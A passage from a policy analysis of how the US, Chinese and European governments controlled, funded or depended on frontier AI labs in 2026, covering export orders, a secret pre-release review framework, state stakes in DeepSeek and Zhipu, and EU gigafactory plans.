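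US export controls on encryption made foreign customers less safe without keeping strong encryption from America's rivals. Researchers published the methods, and programmers abroad wrote their own software. People exported the code of PGP, a free encryption program, as a printed book because the rules did not cover books. The government dropped most of the controls by 2000.

A closed model is much easier to control than an encryption program because users never get a copy. Anthropic could cut off users worldwide at once in June, but nobody could recall the encryption program PGP. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much more like encryption software. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model called Kimi K3. British and American government testers tried it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. It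 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. Leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

Controls on closed models can therefore delay the spread of hacking ability while that gap lasts. They would be harder to apply to an American open-weight model. Some judges in the 1990s held that source code was speech under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are also speech, but thinks any licensing system should protect free speech anyway.

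### Thirty days before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and computer security that directed the security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the government would then create a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify. If it was, they could give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing".

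On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that the order had in practice made approval of new models mandatory, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

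The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, calls the framework a de facto licensing system. Outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether a participating lab could also show its model to a foreign government. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

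The order differs from a licensing law in one respect. It invokes no statute that would support compulsory licences, so a lab that releases a model without showing it to the government breaks no licensing rule. But the government could then send the lab a letter like the one Anthropic received, or stop buying from it, and few labs would take that risk to avoid a 30-day wait. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as typical of an administration that prefers wide discretion to ordinary rules.

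Some observers still see the order as progress. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the planned test, because a workable system of compulsory review would need a way to measure when a model becomes dangerous. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them. It is harder to justify secrecy about which models the framework covers and how the government decides.

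An open licensing system would protect the labs better than an informal one, though it would be slower, which matters when a new model may appear every few months. The FCC gave China Telecom its reasons, and the company could challenge them in court. A company whose release the government has delayed informally may have no written decision to challenge, and its competitors cannot check whether officials treated everyone alike. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* also described a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

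### The cryptography request

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement, and did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods.

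The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the statement.

The NSA's concern is understandable because replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, and in the meantime anyone who learned how to exploit the weaknesses could read private messages or forge digital signatures. But a pause at two American labs would help only if nobody else was close to the same results. Both labs made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others could too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026),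 but opposes slowing research because discoveries may not stay in one country or a few labs.

Neither the news reports nor the statement mentioned a law that would let the NSA order a pause. A request can still influence companies that need the government's goodwill to release their next models.

### Which instruments the government used

The table applies the seven instruments from telecoms, chipmaking and arms supply to the frontier labs.

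| Instrument | Used on frontier labs by December 2026? | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating licence | Not formally | Voluntary government access before release; limited first release of GPT-5.6 |
| Foreign-ownership limit | No fixed limit | CFIUS can review purchases and some minority stakes |
| Duty to serve | No | Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not |
| Subsidy with conditions | Not on the scale of the CHIPS Act | The Pentagon tried to attach "all lawful uses" to a purchase, not a grant |
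| Export control | Yes | The letter of 12 June |
| State shareholding | No | Proposals only |
| Exclusion of suppliers | Yes | Designation of Anthropic, which stands under the 2018 law; Lin blocked the wider ban |

The NSA's request does not fit any row, because it was neither a legal order nor a condition of a contract.

The government clearly used only two of the seven, and both are ways to stop a lab from supplying someone. It had no ready way to make a lab supply a model on terms the lab rejected, as the Pentagon had wanted in February. The Defense Production Act might have worked, but it would have required Anthropic to serve the government first, not to serve everyone.

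A telephone company's duty to serve is broader, because it covers ordinary customers. A similar duty for AI labs might have weakened Anthropic's right to refuse lawful military uses, and it could also make it harder for labs to turn away customers they consider dangerous. But it would give businesses and hospitals that rely on a model some protection if the lab dropped them. The duty would not have kept Fable running in June, because a common carrier still has to obey an export order.

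## 2017 to 2026: China's state funding and control of its AI companies

Unlike the US government, the Chinese state both invests in its AI labs and decides which chatbots they may offer to the public. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at late-2026 rates). The plan set targets but had no budget, so ministries, cities and state banks had to provide the money.

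### Sums announced and sums invested

Much of the state funding comes through government guidance funds. A government places public money with fund managers, who are supposed to add private money and choose the companies. If a city puts 200 million yuan into a fund of 1 billion yuan and asks the manager to invest one and a half times that amount locally, the manager has to put 300 million yuan into companies in the city and can invest the other 700 million anywhere. The press reports a fund of 1 billion yuan, five times what the city contributed. Some of the remaining 800 million may come from state-owned companies or another guidance fund, so adding up the sizes of the funds can count the same public money twice.

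Many government guidance funds never reach their announced size. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) found that officials had set up 1,741 of these funds across all industries by early 2020. The funds had a combined target of 11 trillion yuan but had raised 4.76 trillion, or 43%.

| Source of money | Announced | What is behind the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
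| National AI industry fund, January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | Nearly all from the state's third chip fund, so most of it was not new money |
| National venture guidance fund, 2025 | About 1 trillion yuan over 20 years | 100 billion from the central government; the rest has to come from others |
| Bank of China, January 2025 | At least 1 trillion yuan over five years | Mostly loans, to the whole AI supply chain |
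| Shanghai's AI vouchers, July 2025 | 1 billion yuan | Discounts for companies, 600 million of it on computing power |

The venture guidance fund is by far the larger of the two national funds, but it is for start-ups. It mainly backs companies worth less than 500 million yuan and can invest at most 50 million yuan in each, so it is no use to a frontier lab. Some provinces have also made computing cheaper by cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips.

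### State investors join DeepSeek

DeepSeek became China's best-known lab without any of this state money. Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026) reported that its only backer until 2026 was High-Flyer, a hedge fund owned by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek then needed more computing power and better pay for its staff, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026).

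The company raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026. Liang put in 20 billion, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The national AI fund invested 0.98 billion, which was less than 2% of the round and less than 2% of the fund's announced size.

State investors were much more important in the second round, in October. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, and state investors supplied about 27% of the money, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), which summarises a report by The Information. Their share was about 28 billion yuan ($4.2 billion). The state investors include the insurer China Life and the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, which the United States shut out of its networks. China Mobile alone supplied about 7.7% of the round, according to registration records in Yicai Global's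 *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

DeepSeek has not confirmed how much it raised, and the public register doesn't establish the total. The partnership that holds the new investors' shares has registered contributions of only 3.4 billion yuan, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026).

The partnership owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. If state investors paid for 27% of that stake, they hold about 4.7% of the company, or roughly 5% including the national AI fund's earlier stake. They got no votes. Liang's company kept 0.0001% of the partnership but remains its managing partner, so Liang still controls how the partnership votes.

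The national AI fund may be an exception, as the only outside investor with votes of its own. In the first round, every outside investor except the fund had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). About 0.2% of the votes would be too few to decide anything, but under Chinese company law even a very small direct shareholder can ask to inspect a company's accounts.

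Zheng also confirms that DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities, a state-controlled broker that invested in the second round, to prepare a listing in Shanghai. A listing would require DeepSeek to disclose much more about its owners.

### Zhipu's city shareholders

Zhipu, also called Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so its shareholders are disclosed. Its founders and the staff vehicles they control held about 30% after the listing. Funds that got most of their money from public bodies held about 16.5%. Most of these funds belong to cities or city districts, and each fund owned less than 4%.

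City funds invested late in Zhipu, which raised 8.4 billion yuan before it listed. Funds from Tianjin, Beijing, Hangzhou, Chengdu, Zhuhai and Shanghai provided 3.4 billion of the 4.4 billion yuan (78%) in its last private round, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, which cut the company off from American technology, and several of the cities invested after that.

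Zhipu's local state investors seem to have wanted their money spent locally. The company has a subsidiary in each of the six cities. It founded its main Tianjin subsidiary two months before the Tianjin fund invested 950 million yuan, and the subsidiary's registered capital is also 950 million yuan. A Beijing subsidiary has registered capital of 300 million yuan, the same amount that a fund from the city's Daxing district invested. This could be good for local employment, but a lab that spreads its work over six cities to please its shareholders probably spends some of the money badly.

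City shareholders can also bring customers. According to The Exchange Asia's *China's AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers*, local-government funds helped Zhipu win contracts from state-owned companies, though the article names no specific contract.

The investment has paid off so far, at least on paper. Wu and Singh reported in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing* that Zhipu raised HK$4.35 billion in Hong Kong and that by June its shares had risen more than tenfold. Each yuan invested in the last private round was then worth about 17 yuan. But the early shareholders cannot sell until January 2027, and Zhipu's loss in 2024 was more than nine times its revenue. It now plans a second listing to fund 15 billion yuan of projects. Zhipu, whose registered name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, describes the plan in *Proposed Issue of A Shares and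 Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026) as "actively responding to national development strategies".

Alibaba, the online shopping and cloud company that develops the Qwen models, needs state investors much less because it has large profits to draw on. In February 2025 it said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than twice what DeepSeek raised across both rounds.

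| | DeepSeek | Zhipu | Alibaba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs it | Liang, the founder | The founders | A partnership of senior managers that nominates most directors |
| Main source of money | A hedge fund, then private investors | Private investors and city funds, then a listing | Its own business |
| State-linked holding | About 5% | About 16.5% at listing | 1% of a media subsidiary |
| What the holding brings | No votes, except perhaps for the national AI fund | Ordinary votes, split among many funds | A board seat in that subsidiary |

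### Does state money help?

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, compares the AI companies that government and private funds chose. From 2000 to 2023, government funds invested about $184 billion in some 9,600 AI companies. They spread their money more widely across the country than private funds did and chose companies with weaker early results. Those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen, and private investors often invested in companies after the government had.

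That looks like good judgement, since officials may know about promising companies that investors in Beijing or Shenzhen overlook. But a small, weak company can grow quickly in percentage terms without becoming important. Some of the growth may also come from public contracts awarded after the public investment, as reportedly happened with Zhipu.

Studies of China's subsidies in general find worse results. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) covers companies listed in China from 2007 to 2018. It found that less productive companies tended to get more in subsidies, and that productivity then grew more slowly in companies that got more. Even subsidies for research and innovation did not raise productivity, although subsidised companies did employ more people. International Monetary Fund economists estimated in 2025 that China's industrial policy costs about 4% of national output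 a year and lowers productivity across the economy by about 1.2% by drawing workers and capital into less productive uses. Neither study is about frontier AI, where governments aim partly for security and may accept a poor return.

State money may also put off the best companies. In *Investing with the Government*, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) asked Chinese fund managers to rate invented investor profiles, which varied at random. The researchers promised to use the answers to introduce the managers to real investors, which gave the managers a reason to answer honestly. On average, private managers disliked investors with government ties, mainly because they expected political interference, and the most successful managers disliked them most. The managers ran funds rather than AI labs, but DeepSeek fits the pattern. It went without state money for as long as it could, and gave almost no voting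 rights in return when it did accept some.

### Registration and board seats

The state can control what a chatbot tells the public without those votes. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, had registered 346 services by March 2025.

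A technical standard from 2024 sets out the tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers 31 risks, from discrimination to undermining state power. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The last limit stops a company from passing by making its model refuse almost everything.

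This is much closer to a telecom licence than anything in American AI law is. A company knows in advance that it needs approval, whereas Anthropic did not know that in June 2026. But the regulator can reject a model for political reasons, and the rules are much stricter about what a model may say than about whether it could help someone build a weapon.

China also has a version of the golden share, called the special management share. A state body typically buys 1% of a subsidiary and appoints a director. In 2021 a company linked to the Cyberspace Administration did this at ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, and in 2023 another did so at an Alibaba media subsidiary. These shares mainly give officials a say over news and video, whereas Britain's share in BT could stop a takeover. There is no public sign of one at DeepSeek or Zhipu, perhaps because registration already covers their chatbots'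 output.

### Keeping people and technology in China

American newspapers reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and that some DeepSeek staff had handed in their passports. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets or that the United States would detain them. China has published no such rule, so the number of people affected is hard to estimate.

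Moving abroad does not necessarily put a Chinese AI company beyond the state's control. The Chinese founders of Manus, an AI agent, moved their company to Singapore in 2025 and sold it to Meta that December for more than $2 billion. The Chinese government opened a review, reportedly barred two founders from leaving the country, and in April 2026 prohibited the sale and told the parties to undo it. In the Broadcom case, by contrast, CFIUS had feared that it would lose its power over the deal once the buyer became American.

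In 2020 China added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

China's policy on chips has been harder to enforce. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Chinese regulators began to press companies to stop buying the Nvidia chips they could still get. In September 2025 they reportedly told the largest technology companies to cancel orders for one of these chips, and state-funded data centres in the early stages of construction later had to remove foreign chips. This gives Huawei and other domestic chipmakers customers, but it makes the labs' work harder. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips after the authorities encouraged it to, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. 杨 reports that the rising price of Nvidia's best chips was one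 reason DeepSeek doubled the size of its second funding round.

### What the state gives up with open weights

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all published the weights of leading models, and companies abroad have built products on them. Once the weights are public, China cannot cut off foreign users the way Anthropic did in June 2026, or control what people do to the models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions China censors.

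Many users will not take that trouble, so some of the state's influence remains in the weights they download. In September 2025 a US government testing centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims from the Chinese government roughly four times as often as American models did. The centre has an interest in that result, but other researchers have also found censored answers in downloaded copies.

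Open weights weaken the state's control much less inside China. Anyone who builds a public chatbot there on DeepSeek's weights still needs approval, and the researchers who will make the next model live in the country. The government could also order a company to keep that model closed. Doing so would lose foreign users and goodwill, but the government may accept that loss if a model becomes good enough at hacking to threaten China's own networks.

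### Who pays if a lab fails

If DeepSeek failed completely, state-linked investors would lose about 29 billion yuan. Private investors would lose far more, including the 20 billion that Liang put in. If Zhipu failed, the cities would bear a larger share of the losses. In the United States, the federal government holds no shares, and the first losses would fall on cloud companies, private investors, foreign state funds and, since the listings, pension savers.

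Chinese state funds often try to pass investment losses on to companies and their founders. Investors in Zhipu's private rounds had the right to make it buy back their shares. They gave up that right when Zhipu applied to list, but would have regained it if the listing had failed. A bankrupt company cannot buy back its shares, so Chinese funds, including state-backed ones, have also pursued founders personally. Officials have reason to insist on such terms because losing public money can end their careers. In January 2025 the State Council told governments to stop judging funds by single failed investments. That should make the funds more willing to take risks, but it also makes it easier to waste money without consequences.

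The state does not rescue every failing company. HSMC, a Wuhan chipmaker that never sold a chip, announced a project worth 128 billion yuan, and its backers had put in about 15 billion by the end of 2019. When the money ran out, the local government took over the company and dismissed its staff in 2021. A lab as prominent as DeepSeek would be harder to abandon, but a rescue would not necessarily include its investors, as is also true in the United States.

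### Refusing the state

Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon, sued, and won one of its two cases. A Chinese lab could hardly do the same. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. Companies can sue government agencies over many decisions, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and decisions from foreign-investment security reviews are final by law. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant from going public in what would have been the largest listing in history, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. No court examined whether the regulators were punishing Ma, as a judge in San Francisco did in Anthropic's case.

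The difference is smaller when the American government invokes security. Anthropic lost its other case, and in June it switched off its models in response to a letter alone. Chinese companies can resist quietly. They kept ordering Nvidia's chips for months while officials urged them to buy Chinese ones, and the government allowed some purchases because its own labs needed the chips.

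## 2023 to 2026: how Europe and other states without a leading lab responded

The American and Chinese governments have jurisdiction over frontier labs, while almost every other government is only a customer. The two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI and produced all fifty top-ranked models, according to an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. When the June 2026 export order cut allied governments off from Anthropic's best models, their contracts gave them no remedy.

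### Chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). International networks tend to form around a few hubs because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). One of their examples was SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries banks' messages about international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American pressure and a new European law.

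The June order is an example of the chokepoint effect. The United States can also use American companies to monitor other states. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) points to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that can require American cloud companies to give US authorities data they store abroad. A ministry that drafts its negotiating position with an American model risks exposing that position to the US government.

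An AI customer such as a hospital can switch models on its own, whereas a bank can't leave SWIFT by itself because other banks still use it. The hospital stays with an American lab mainly because the lab's model is better and switching takes work, so a good enough substitute would let it leave.

### Reactions to the June order

Within a day, leading figures in the French presidential race were warning of an "AI war" and calling for independence, according to Boursorama's *"Guerre de l'IA", "souveraineté"* (2026). The European Commission was milder, saying that the controls "should not be discriminatory", Euronews reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). France's AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said in RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026) that the suspension would help Europe reduce its dependence.

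President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* (2026) reported that he also called the American measure strictly nationalist and looked for a way round it. Five days after the order, at a summit in Évian, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the blocked models, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026).

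The US government exempted trusted partners nine days later. The summit may have helped, but the timing is the only public evidence that it did. The exemption covered only Mythos, while most foreign users wanted Fable. Tighter safeguards probably did more than diplomacy to bring Fable back.

### The comparison with GPS

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, China build BeiDou and Russia revive GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

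Galileo's first services started in December 2016, 14 years after European governments approved it. The governments had expected private companies to pay two thirds of the cost of deploying the satellites, but talks with the companies collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers paid the full cost.

Europe could wait because navigation does not change much, and a signal that arrives ten years late is still useful. Waiting is harder in frontier AI, where the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, a country that could just afford to match the leaders today would need about 43 times as much money to do so three years later.

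Better methods, however, halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $50 million in computing to train would cost a little over $2 million to match three years later, even if chips had not improved. The GPS comparison explains well why allies want their own models, but it makes catching up look easier than it is.

### Mistral's shareholders

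France had started well before the June order. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and Bpifrance first backed them in a 2023 round of about €105 million led by the American firm Lightspeed. More American venture firms invested in later rounds, as did Microsoft and Nvidia.

The French state's share of Mistral has stayed small. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, contributed €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company. Bpifrance, France's state investment bank, and the other investors together contributed the remaining €400 million, enough for about 3.4%. Mistral could almost certainly have raised the money without the French state.

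France may have helped more as a customer. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. A defence contract gives a young company income and a reference it can show other governments, and it gives the ministry a supplier that the US government can't easily cut off.

But Mistral is small compared with OpenAI. Its 2025 round raised about $2 billion, a sixtieth of what OpenAI raised the following March. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that Mistral runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres but has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek. Its plans for a much larger site depend on foreign partners. In May 2025 Mistral and Bpifrance announced a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris with Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the campus would cost about $57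 billion, roughly four times what Mistral was worth that September.

### Seven gigafactories, and who pays for them

The EU's plan is much bigger, but little of the money has been committed so far. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC, through which the EU and participating countries share supercomputers, invited companies to bid to build up to seven large AI data centres called gigafactories. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, breaks the headline figure of €30 billion into €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), only about €1 billion of EU money was firm, and member states were expected to match it. Most of the rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

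The governments won't pay for construction, but they commit to buying computing time once a site is running. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's share is capped at 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and that the participating states must at least match it. The table applies these terms to a €5 billion site, with 68% of that spent on computing equipment, as in Van Nieuwerburgh's breakdown. It assumes that the states match the EU exactly and that seven sites share the firm money equally.

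| | At the 17% limit | With the money now firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | €578 million | €143 million |
| Participating states | €578 million | €143 million |
| Public share of the whole cost | 23% | 6% |

Private investors therefore have to raise nearly all the money at the start, and they need other customers. The tender allows large American cloud companies to be early anchor customers, and its sovereignty conditions may not cover the services they sell from the site. Open Future sees this as a contradiction because the programme is meant to make Europe less dependent on those companies. But few European companies need computing on this scale, and a site without customers would not make Europe more independent either.

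The chips will also be American for now. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). The tender asks for at least 75,000 chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three, for a total of at least 600,000. One American data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000.

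In 2025 the Commission received 76 informal proposals for AI gigafactories. By late October 2026 it had received no formal bids and had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids was a bad sign but not a decisive one, because bidders for large contracts often file at the last moment. At least one group was still preparing in mid-November, when the Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land for a site at Móra la Nova, as Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026) reported. The number of bids was not yet public in early December.

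The plan relies on private investors for two thirds of the money, as Galileo did. If they hold back again, European governments will have to decide whether to pay for it all themselves. High electricity prices make the sites less attractive to investors. Electricity can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report cited by McNeil.

### Britain's supercomputers

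Britain has set a smaller goal and made more progress. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, its public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, mostly through Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. The government has committed £2 billion to reach twenty times the original capacity by 2030. It also has £500 million to invest in British AI companies and plans to build a £750 million national supercomputer. A group of British firms is using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight model.

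None of this would produce a frontier lab. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, £2 billion would buy a little over 60 megawatts of capacity, at most half of one such cluster. But British researchers can use Isambard-AI whatever the US government decides about American models.

### Six layers of protection

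Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state other than the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier AI. They recommend several cheaper protections, so that losing access to foreign models would weaken a country's services but not stop them.

| Layer | Evidence in its favour | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiated access | Some partners got an exemption within two weeks in June | No published guarantee for next time |
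| Running models at home | Britain and the EU already have the machines | Little use in a cut-off without a model the country can keep |
| Open-weight models | Foreign governments can't switch off a stored copy | Weaker than the best closed models, and China may stop publishing them |
| Pooled regional capacity | The EU has put €2.6 billion into 19 smaller AI centres, by EuroHPC JU's count | The gigafactories are still a plan |
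| Talent | Far fewer AI researchers now move to the United States | Little sign that national programmes caused this |
| Basic security | Most successful attacks still use familiar weaknesses | Does not replace a lost model |

The evidence is strongest for basic security measures, such as updating software and changing default passwords. They cost little and help whether or not a country has access to the best models.

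The next option is to run open-weight models on domestic machines, and a government needs both. The June order would not have affected a ministry with this arrangement. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips to run its Kimi K3 model. Woodward and Rogoyski put a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, and at that rate 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A government would need many such sets to serve its hospitals and ministries, so their estimate of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a national service is plausible.

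It would have had a worse model, though. In one test of 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never succeeded in running arbitrary code, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. Many defensive jobs, such as sorting through security logs, don't need that skill, but it would help a defender find new flaws before an attacker does.

Open weights are also becoming a political issue. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral and others published a defence of open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite to officials. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves, because an American cloud company would have to obey a ban, while a copy on a server in Lyon would keep working.

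The paper also puts a lot of weight on negotiated access, but its own example of Galileo weakens that case. In its account, Europe built Galileo because an ally's assurances are never fully credible. If so, a promise of access to American models is useful but too uncertain to rely on. The UAE got unusually good terms for chips, yet G42's approval expires in April 2027.

### Sovereignty as a product

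Yew and colleagues doubt that much of what governments buy as "sovereign AI" makes them independent. They read Nvidia's blog posts on the subject from 2019 to 2025, along with material from cloud companies and model developers. Nvidia's chief executive has said that "every country needs sovereign AI", and the company was working with more than ten governments. It trained over 100,000 developers in India to use its products and urged Japan to generate more electricity for AI. A government that follows this advice gets a domestic data centre that relies on foreign chips and on staff who know one company's tools.

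The paper compares this with the Middle East before governments there nationalised their oil. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and presented itself as a builder of the nation. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, used complicated formulas to calculate Iran's royalties, which turned a quarrel about control into a technical discussion. Even when later contracts gave them more formal authority, governments often could not inspect what the companies were doing. Yew and colleagues see the same danger in "sovereign" clouds, where the customer's data stays in Europe but an American company runs the service and can cut it off.

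CNAS's figures support them. About 70% of the national projects it tracked had at least one foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners were American. The index concluded that building national data centres mostly moves a country's dependence from one American product to another.

The criticism is stronger for cloud services than for chips, because an American company can stop a cloud service in a day but can't take back chips it has sold. Yew and colleagues also studied mainly companies' sales pitches, which are weak evidence of how much control governments have in practice.

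They acknowledge that oil differs from AI because oil companies came to buy something the host country had, whereas AI companies come to sell. Saudi Arabia could buy out Aramco because the oil was in its ground. It took 25% in 1973 and raised its stake to 60% by 1974 and 100% by 1980. A country that took over an American data centre would instead get chips that were losing value every month.

### What partial control is worth

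Woodward and Rogoyski reply to the sceptics that independence is the wrong test. They think the realistic aim is "managed interdependence", in which a country has real control over how it uses AI and a fallback if its supplier leaves. A fallback also helps in negotiations, because a country that loses less when talks fail has less reason to give way.

Suppose a year without American models would cost a country €10 billion, and models it ran itself could recover 70% of that loss. A year-long cut-off would then cost €3 billion, so the country should concede no more than that to avoid one. A fallback costing €500 million a year would pay for itself if the chance of a year-long cut-off were above about 7% a year. In a 19-day interruption like the one in June, the fallback would save only about €360 million, so the case for it depends on the risk of a longer one.

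Europe also has a chokepoint, because no other company makes ASML's most advanced machines. Withholding them would be difficult, since ASML builds a key component in California, where American law applies, and fewer machines would eventually mean fewer chips for Europe too. American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to resist another cut-off, but that did not prevent the order in June.

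Galileo is better evidence that partial control helps. In 2001 the Pentagon urged European defence ministers to reconsider the project. In June 2004, eighteen months before the first test satellite flew, the United States signed an agreement to make GPS and Galileo work together. But Europe had to change its planned signals so that the American military could jam Galileo in a war without disturbing its own GPS signals.
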